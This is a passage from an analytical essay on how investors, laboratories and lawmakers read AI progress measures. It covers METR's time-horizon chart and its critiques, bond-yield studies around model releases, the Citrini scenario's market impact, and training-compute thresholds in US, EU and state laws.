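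METR then times people with relevant skills on the same tasks. They have not seen the particular task before, and they use nearly the same tools as the AI. METR's Joel Becker said in *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, that there are typically about three people per task. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. METR's David Rein says in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* that nobody has timed people on about a third of the tasks, so staff estimate how long people would need.

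Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The curve has two parameters, h and β:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are one to one, which is a 50% chance of success. Becker said that the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the curve then gives these predictions:

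| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 36% |

The 99% row is calculated, not measured. To measure reliability that high, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length and almost no grading errors. The 50% row means that the model can probably do about half of the 12-hour tasks, not that it has an even chance on each one. METR's co-founder Beth Barnes says that on almost all tasks a model succeeds every time or fails every time.

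Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. This estimate depends on where the line starts, as METR showed in its January 2026 update.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
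| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Extending the first trend from a horizon of 12 hours gives about 43 hours a year later, while extending the last trend gives more than 200 hours.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change of tasks. METR had just replaced an older suite of 170 tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, for largely the same models. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Someone who saw only the two doubling times might have thought that AI progress had sped up.

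Becker at first trusted the slower trend because it was based on more data. He changed his mind when later models kept falling near a four-month trend, so even METR's own staff learned from the new points.

### Running out of hard tasks

The curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which Lee says is why the upper end of its interval was so high.

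In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes the alarm this caused on social media, where even a usually sober forecaster worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained at higher success rates. But the 80% horizon is only a little over two doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about nine months if horizons double every four months. METR also derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

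METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

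### Investors and the chart

Marcus writes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the chart reached the Financial Times in 2025. A New York Times article from April 2026, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star also carried, compares the chart to Moore's law and to the analyst Mary Meeker's slides, which moved markets during the internet boom. The article reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. Much of that spending would have happened without the chart. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, two months before METR first published the chart.

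The Times article names no investor who bought or sold anything because of the chart. Tracy Alloway, a host of Odd Lots, said investors were basing a lot of decisions on METR's charts. Her example was a Reddit user who responded to the estimate for Claude Opus by asking how to invest in OpenAI, which did not make the model.

Alessio Fanelli, who co-hosts the technology podcast Latent Space, called the METR time-horizon chart probably the most quoted chart in the investment decks he sees. He sees many decks, so his remark is useful evidence that the chart is common in them, though he did not name any. The chart's appearance in a deck shows only that the deck mentions it or, at most, uses it as part of an argument.

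METR's president, Chris Painter, told Odd Lots that the organization does not get "an enormous amount of inbound from investment firms", though venture capitalists sometimes get in touch. He would still rather Wall Street knew what was coming. METR deals more with laboratories than with governments because it needs access to the laboratories' models. Painter thinks governments spend less time than the companies on assessing frontier capabilities.

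Even if Painter's account is right, the chart could be heavily used, because anyone can copy it without contacting METR. But an investor who only copies it may miss what METR's staff could explain. For example, Becker told Odd Lots that leading companies' research spending on compute had grown about as fast as time horizons. He thought a slowdown unlikely in the next few years because the companies had already built or planned the data centres. An investor in chip makers would probably learn more from that than from another point on the chart.

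### What laboratories learn from their scores

Laboratories are in frequent contact with METR and have plenty of evidence of their own. They give METR free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models. Philanthropies provide most of its funding. The New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores.

A narrow lead on the chart is nearly meaningless. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a post for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a forum post, points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the models'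 results are correlated, but the difference between two close competitors is still mostly noise.

A laboratory can also raise its score without making its model better in general. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Becker suspects that METR's tasks increasingly resemble the ones that companies train on, since both have to be easy to grade automatically. If he is right, a higher score partly confirms that the company's training worked on the kind of task it trained on, which the company would already know from its own tests.

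The chart also lags because it covers only public models. In its 11-week study of Anthropic, METR found three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The review's main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's staff could see without METR's public chart that this index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

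Laboratories may have gained more from METR's way of measuring than from their scores. Naam compared METR's horizons with internal results from OpenAI and Google, which also covered tasks of different lengths. Sorting tasks by length is a simple idea, so this does not prove that either company took it from METR. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. The chart could still help OpenAI's managers judge how investors and customers were likely to see the company.

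Followers learn little about their own models from the chart. METR has a small staff and concentrates on models that might be the most capable, so it tests few Chinese ones. Becker estimated that Chinese models were nine to 12 months behind American ones, and thought the gap in time horizons was probably larger than the gap in benchmark scores.

### Common misreadings

The METR post, from January 2026, corrects several mistakes that its author often saw. Other METR staff and outside writers have described similar ones.

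- A time horizon is not how long a model works alone. It measures the human labour a model can replace, and the model usually finishes much faster. Joe Weisenthal, the other host of Odd Lots, admitted that he had first assumed Claude Opus 4.6 could go off and work for 11 hours and 59 minutes.
- The chart covers software and research tasks, not work in general. Time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.
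- The estimates are imprecise. The post's author had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
- A company cannot simply hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation either, because a better model fails in more complicated ways, and each failure takes a person longer to fix.
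- The human times are not those of a company's best engineers, who would be faster. METR's tasks also need no background knowledge of a project, and a lot of real work does.
- The chart does not date the arrival of AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many people took it as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. The METR post notes that one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how much harder each doubling is than the last, can move the date of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

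The corrections reached far fewer people than the chart. According to Latent Space's hosts, one version of the chart got millions of views on social media, while METR's clarifications got 69,000. Thompson, a journalist, sees this as a general problem with measures, which lose precision as they become memes.

### Witkin's critique and the replies

Witkin published his critique in January 2026. He thinks the chart's problems go well beyond misreading, and The New York Times quotes him as calling the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A computer grades every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, few limit the resources a model can use, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased group of people, drawn from its staff's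 peers.

Weisenthal raised a related worry with Becker, that people paid by the hour have a reason to work slowly. Becker replied that METR pays bonuses for finishing quickly and for beating others who attempt the same task. He conceded that the human times leave a lot to be desired, and said that ideally METR would have had a hundred people attempt each task. But he argued that the errors matter less than they seem to. If better engineers had done every task in half the time, every horizon would halve and models would reach any given horizon one doubling time later, but the doubling time itself would stay the same.

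ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

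This supports Becker's reply, provided that the errors are about the same at every length. The METR post credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, with pointing out that they may not be, because nobody has timed most of the longest tasks. The effect on recent trends could be large. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320, which is a doubling about every 113 days. If METR overestimated the long tasks and the second figure should be 160, the doubling time would be 193 days, and the acceleration would disappear. METR may instead have underestimated the length of its harder tasks by giving them to stronger people, which would hide some of the progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did.

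In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. METR had assumed that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 probably overstated the improvement, but the nearly flat stretch can't explain the later rise from one hour to five.

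None of these replies answers Witkin's point about realism, and METR's own research partly supports it. In METR's 2025 trial, developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's 2026 follow-up estimated a speed-up of about 20%, which is small compared with the growth in time horizons. The two studies did not measure the same thing as the chart, but a reader who had seen only the chart would probably have expected a larger speed-up.

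A commenter on Witkin's article in Transformer objected that the chart clearly contains some signal, so the useful question is how far it should change one's mind. This seems right. There is good evidence of fast exponential growth on software tasks that a computer can grade. The evidence is weaker for the acceleration since 2024, and weaker still for any particular model's horizon or for what a horizon means for ordinary jobs.

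### Who was misled, and whether they still learned

Investors were probably the audience most likely to be misled by the chart. They often see it in somebody else's presentation, without its error bars or a note that it covers only software tasks. Unlike laboratory staff, who can compare the chart with their own models' daily work, they have no internal records to check it against. Many also own shares that would rise if the most dramatic reading were true. Officials may have misread the chart just as badly, but fewer of them were probably using it, since METR had limited dealings with governments.

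Mistaking a 12-hour horizon for 12 hours of unattended work matters more for some decisions than for others. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in a chip maker mainly needs to know that AI capabilities are growing quickly, and would have much the same reasons to buy despite the mistake. An investor betting against software companies, as Aschenbrenner's fund did, needs to know which jobs AI can already do reliably, so the mistake could be expensive.

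Latent Space's other host, swyx, credited METR with being the first to show how much better Claude Opus 4.5 was, before many programmers found out for themselves over the New Year holiday. Becker answered that the model had also made a big jump on other benchmarks, so people who followed those benchmarks closely had less to learn from METR.

A large change of belief can also leave a reader no closer to the truth. Suppose an investor wants to know how long a software task a company can give Claude Opus 4.6 and expect success 80% of the time, which is 2.4 hours on the curve above. The investor first guesses 30 minutes, then sees the chart and settles on 12 hours. The first guess was about five times too low and the second is five times too high, so the investor's estimate is no more accurate, although a survey would record a 24-fold change of belief. If the same investor had also thought that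 AI progress had stalled, the chart would have corrected that.

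## Investor reports and asset prices

Investors' presentations often include METR's chart, and some use Epoch AI's data. These slides are evidence of what investment firms wanted to show other people. Bond and share prices reflect what investors did with their money, and they have moved around the time of several pieces of AI news, but it is harder to tell what investors learned from that news.

### Epoch AI's data in investors' slides

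In May 2025 the venture capital firm BOND published *Trends*, a 340-page slide deck on AI written mainly by Mary Meeker, a former Wall Street analyst. Meeker, Simons and colleagues (2025) say they set out to compile the basic trends in AI and found that updating one chart often meant updating another. According to *AI Trends* (2025), a guide posted on a forum for British investment professionals, 77 of the slides cover users, usage and capital spending, and 24 cover the cost of computing.

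The AI Economy's *10 Charts That Define the AI Boom, According to Mary Meeker* picks out one slide that uses Epoch AI's data. It shows training datasets growing by more than 250% a year over 15 years. At that rate, datasets would have become 3.5 times as large each year and about 145 million times as large over the whole period. An analyst cannot value a company from the growth rate without knowing what the data cost and what customers will pay for the results. The slide uses the figure to support the general point that AI has grown very fast, which is at most a weak use of the data in an argument. The venture firm BOND gave the deck away, so it presumably did not think the data gave it an edge over other firms.

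The annual *State of AI Report*, from the venture firm Air Street Capital, is also a free deck that compiles other people's research. A chart reused in such a deck is the same kind of weak evidence.

Published compute trends could matter more in a bank's forecast of capital spending. If an analyst assumes that the largest training runs use four times as much compute each year and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending on those runs grows about 2.9 times a year. If the publisher revised the four to three, forecast growth would fall to 2.1 times a year, and forecast spending after two years would be a little more than half the earlier figure. But companies also use chips for much more than their largest training runs, and they tell investors directly how much they plan to spend in the coming year. The published trend would therefore add most to forecasts for later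 years, which company plans do not cover.

### What interest rates could reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to infer investors' beliefs from interest rates in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which they first posted in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Both beliefs should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a standard model,

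real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth − an allowance for uncertainty

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ = 1 and no uncertainty or risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues in an appendix that investors think transformative AI is unlikely, since interest rates would otherwise be high. It also predicts that shares in companies AI can replace would fall, while shares in companies that make AI or complement it would rise.

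Low interest rates are better evidence against investors being confident of an AI boom than against their giving it a modest probability. If investors are certain that growth will be 30% a year from the sixth year onwards, the ten-year rate in the example is 17%. If they give this a 50% chance, the rate is 7.7%, and if they give it a 10% chance, it is 3.8%. The last figure is less than one percentage point above the rate with no AI boom, and many other things could move rates that much.

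Economists also disagree about whether growth raises interest rates in practice. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where people expect faster growth. They acknowledge that the link can fail in some models, for example if consumers are short-sighted or if growth brings new kinds of goods that people want to save for.

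### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in interest rates around AI news might be more informative than the level of rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied such changes in the yields on US government bonds, which are the annual returns that buyers lock in. They chose bonds because share prices depend on companies' future profits as well as on interest rates.

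The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. To sort good news about AI progress from bad, they used a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

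Sixteen of the releases were in 2025, so the windows around their dates overlap a lot. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that lets one day belong to several windows. They then drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often the changes around those dates were as large as the changes around the real ones. The table gives the resulting probabilities, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

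| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays no interest before maturity by about 1%. MIT Sloan's article wrongly reports that bond prices fell, which would lead a reader to think investors had been selling bonds.

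The result holds in several checks. One release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bonds a great deal. But yields still fall around the 17 good-news releases when any one, two or three dates are dropped, although the fall is not always statistically significant. For long-term bonds, the falls also remain unusual after Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises and the tone of the news. A stricter test, which shifts the whole series of bond yields in time, gives weaker results for the 17 releases, with p-values of 0.03 for the shorter window and 0.12 for the longer one.

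The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders had early access to models. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. Bond traders probably heard little from testers, though, and unrelated news may explain part of the early falls.

The study is evidence that investors responded to new models, but not that they read forecasts. Metaculus users and bond traders may both have reacted to the same release, and Andrews and Farboodi expected Metaculus to react more slowly. A study of what investors learn from forecasts would need to examine days when a forecast came out but no model did.

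### Why the yields fell

Under the standard formula, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or think an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world so rich that saving is pointless) is less likely. With γ = 2, the average release implies a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to 1.47 percentage points, which would be most of the American economy's usual growth. Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions and discuss several alternatives.

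One possible explanation for lower interest rates around AI releases is that AI makes the rich richer. In Caleb Maresca's model, wealth shifts towards people who own risky assets, so people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less even though the economy grows faster. Ricardo Caballero's version is more optimistic, since the newly rich save much of their gains, which pushes rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors may expect faster growth, which would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default changed little around the releases, which counts against this last explanation.

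*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) finds that yields fall when companies release closed models but rise when they release models that anyone can download. The speed of AI progress alone would not explain this difference.

None of the alternatives clearly explains why yields fell on good news without rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the releases they counted as bad news were not really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of half a percentage point even around the 13 disappointing releases.

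Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post about the first version, answers its title's question with no. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may take the possibility seriously, because yields moved even on government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. The bond manager PIMCO cites the study in arguing that AI may lower interest rates for some years, through demand for safe assets and better government finances, even if it raises growth later. PIMCO is using the study to support a forecast that matters to its business, rather than just quoting a growth rate on a slide. But PIMCO sells bond funds, so it also has a reason to like research that makes bonds look attractive.

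### Old facts and new prices

Repeating a fact that investors already know should not change a price. When a price moves anyway, some investors may have only just noticed the fact (attention), or they may expect others to sell and want to sell first (shared expectations). The move probably reflected one of these if the price drifts back over the following weeks, but if it lasts, investors are more likely to have learned something.

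In *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev studied EntreMed, a small drug company whose shares rose from about $12 to about $52 in one trading day after a front-page article in the New York Times. The newspaper had reported the same discovery five months earlier. The shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, so old news can keep a price high for weeks. This case is only a rough guide to how prices respond to public AI forecasts.

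A lasting price move is also much harder to detect than a sudden one. If a share has unexplained daily changes of about 2%, these add up to a typical change of about 11% over 30 trading days, which would hide a lasting effect of four percentage points. Averaging ten such shares reduces the noise to about 3.5%, but only if their changes are unrelated, and shares that fall on the same story usually move together. This is one reason to pool 30 model releases, as Andrews and Farboodi did, though even their results weaken over the longer window.

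### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm founded by James van Geelen, published a scenario written with the investor Alap Shah. It took the form of a memo from June 2028, after AI agents had replaced huge numbers of office workers. Its main figures were a 38% fall in the S&P 500 share index and unemployment of 10.2% (Lichtenberg 2026). Van Geelen and Shah labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI agents avoid card fees, and cheap new apps replace delivery companies.

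The S&P 500 fell 1% the next day (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Associated Press), and shares in companies that Citrini had named fell much more (Vlastelica and Ford, *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*). But there was plenty of other news, including about tariffs.

| Share or index | Change on 23 February | News that day or just before |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1% | New tariffs and fears about AI |
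| DoorDash, American Express | −6% or worse | Citrini's scenario |
| Visa, Mastercard, Uber | −4% or worse | Citrini's scenario |
| IBM | −13% | Anthropic's post on modernising COBOL, an old programming language used on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | A snowstorm |

Journalists disagreed about what caused the selling. TheStreet Pro called Citrini's scenario the primary reason, while Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* cited fears about AI and the fallout from a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs. Choe put tariffs first and did not mention Citrini. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

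Which stocks fell helps to separate the causes. Tariffs should hurt retailers, which import much of what they sell, but TheStreet Pro reports that retailers were a safe haven that day. Anthropic's post about COBOL explains IBM's fall well but the falls in food delivery stocks poorly.

Citrini's scenario is the most obvious explanation for the fall of at least 6% in DoorDash's shares. Even if the shares usually moved twice as much as the market, the market's 1% fall would explain only about two points of that. The scenario probably moved the shares of the companies it named by several points each, but nobody can say how much of the index's fall it caused.

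FXStreet (2026) commented that the scenario included little that was not already public, and that its more than 20 million views mattered more. Investors were already worried. More than two weeks earlier, Ford and Reinicke (2026) had reported on a sell-off of companies that might lose out to AI. Choe's figures imply that AppLovin, a software company whose shares fell 9.1% on the Monday, had already lost about 38% since the start of the year. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, reported that hedge funds had by then made about $24 billion betting against software shares. Shah told Bloomberg that the market's reaction was larger than expected.

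Shared expectations may have mattered as much as attention. Fortune (2026) called Citrini the top finance newsletter on Substack, so a fund manager who read the piece on Sunday could assume that many others had too, and had a reason to sell early on Monday whether or not the scenario was plausible. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported that the post had "briefly" shaken Wall Street, and such a short effect also fits attention better than information. Comparing the named companies' share prices with those of similar companies over some months would be a stronger test, though noise would make a lasting effect of a few points hard to find.

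IBM's shares fell again in July after a profit warning. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the February fall, which it attributed to the theoretical possibility that AI would displace traditional software. The July fall is a much clearer case of investors responding to new information, because the warning contained new figures from the company. Some of the investors who sold IBM in February may have been right about the company, but the warning does not confirm Citrini's scenario of a collapse of the whole economy.

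### Which investors have most to learn

Among investors, venture funds have the best access to AI companies. A fund with a large stake in a company can usually see the company's accounts and question its managers, and the fund's partners hear a good deal from engineers. A public forecast adds little to what such a fund knows about its own companies, though it may add more about their rivals. Venture funds hold their stakes for years, so a change of belief mostly affects which company they back next.

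Investors in public markets know much less about the laboratories, and insider trading laws limit what they can do with private information. They can act on a free forecast within seconds, but it rarely gives any of them an edge because everyone else can do the same. Pension funds and other investors who hold assets for decades without borrowing are better placed to use a forecast of the next several years than a heavily indebted fund like Situational Awareness was.

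Lenders to data centres see the lease, the tenant's accounts and the building costs, but rarely a laboratory's training results. They need to judge whether anyone will want the building and its chips years from now, and published compute trends are directly relevant. Lenders to software companies similarly need to know whether AI will take their borrowers' customers before the loans fall due.

Information about bad outcomes is especially valuable to a lender because the lender's profit has a ceiling. Suppose a lender earns three points a year above its own costs and loses 40% of the loan if the borrower defaults. If the lender puts the yearly chance of default at 5%, it expects to make one point a year. If a forecast raises that estimate to 10%, the lender expects to lose one point a year, while a forecast that lowers it to 1% raises the expected profit only to 2.6 points.

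Infrastructure lenders probably stand to gain most from public forecasts, if they read them before lending. A lender who reads a forecast after signing may be able to do little except set aside money for losses, whereas a shareholder can sell the same day. Lenders usually keep their credit models private, so even a forecast that changed the terms of a loan might leave no public trace.

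## Compute trends in laws and government reports

Several laws place extra duties on the developer of any model whose training compute passes a fixed threshold. Unlike lenders, who can keep their reasons private, lawmakers have to publish the numbers they use.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Duties it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
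| EU AI Act, Article 51, 2024 | 10^25 | Testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | Safety testing | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### From Senate testimony to 10^26

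The origin of the American threshold is better documented than that of the proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (April 2023), RAND's president, Jason Matheny, urged the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large training runs, and gave 10^27 "bit operations" as an example of the size. American chip export rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Counted that way, 10^27 bit operations are about 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 1.3 × 10^26 with eight-bit ones. His figure may have been an early version of the threshold that followed, although he did not explain how he chose it.

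In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and others, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. The paper argued that compute correlates with a model's capabilities, that developers can calculate it before training, and that anyone who can afford that much compute can also afford to comply. But it made no definite recommendation. It also warned that better algorithms would make models below the threshold steadily more capable, and suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time.

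Jeff Alstott (2023), who worked at RAND, proposed a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to a Senate subcommittee that September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before" and cited no source. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's training compute six months earlier, so he needed an estimate. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold, which fits his description. He could have used a published estimate, but he had also worked at the White House and in the intelligence community and may have had private ones.

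President Biden signed the order six weeks later. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in a letter to Matheny, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially of the section that contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is hostile to the order, which it presents as a plan to control speech, and it overstates the match by claiming that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted the government to require security measures and independent assessments, while the order required companies to report on their own measures and tests. He also suggested that companies report computing clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second,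 which equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The 10^26 threshold is the closest match, and there is a strong case that RAND changed a decision. It is much less clear that officials learned from published compute trends, because they received testimony and draft text from specialists rather than the research itself.

### Europe's 10^25

In autumn 2023 Spain, then chairing the EU's Council of member states, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. France, Germany and other governments opposed the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The European Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, and a draft dated 6 December contained the 10^25 threshold. Negotiators reached a deal two days later.

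The Commission suggested at the time that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, but it also said that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are somewhat hard to reconcile, because setting a threshold to capture current models requires an estimate of how much compute they used. Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor in Germany, thought 10^25 was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it, and he cited a study by the think tank The Future Society. Public estimates were therefore part of the debate by then, although the drafters do not seem to have cited any.

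Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would make it regulate far more companies than it expected. He estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold, assuming that an H100 chip does 2 × 10^15 operations per second, that training uses 40% of that speed, and that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, or $104 million after adding half for failures and bugs. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, and he knew of many companies that had spent more than that on a run.

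### Counting models above the line

Clark was right about the numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 there were over 30 such models. The full list has 33, and Epoch AI thinks another 22 are below the threshold but cannot rule them out.

Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute it knows. It tested this method by hiding known values, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection-2.5 might not belong on the list. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated 10^25 FLOP because the model scored better than an earlier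 one for which the developer had reported that figure.

Readers sometimes treat these estimates as facts. A legal summary by LexisNexis (2025) listed OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 as models that, according to Epoch AI, had already crossed the EU's compute threshold. None of the three has a high-precision estimate on the June list, and o1 has no numerical estimate.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the AI Act counts all the compute meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Published estimates, however, usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). A model that Epoch AI correctly places a little below 10^25 could therefore exceed it under the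 Act.

Epoch AI has also forecast how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In 2024, its *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model above that level and expected the first in 2024 or 2025. That model was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a longer-range forecast in three steps. It projected the compute of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It assumed that other models would use roughly the same fractions of that maximum as in the past, adjusted for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, it projected how many notable models would appear each year and drew each model's compute at random from the resulting distribution.

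| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These counts leave out models that never become public and count a base model and its later versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch AI's data, so the two forecasts are not independent.

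### A fixed number and a moving frontier

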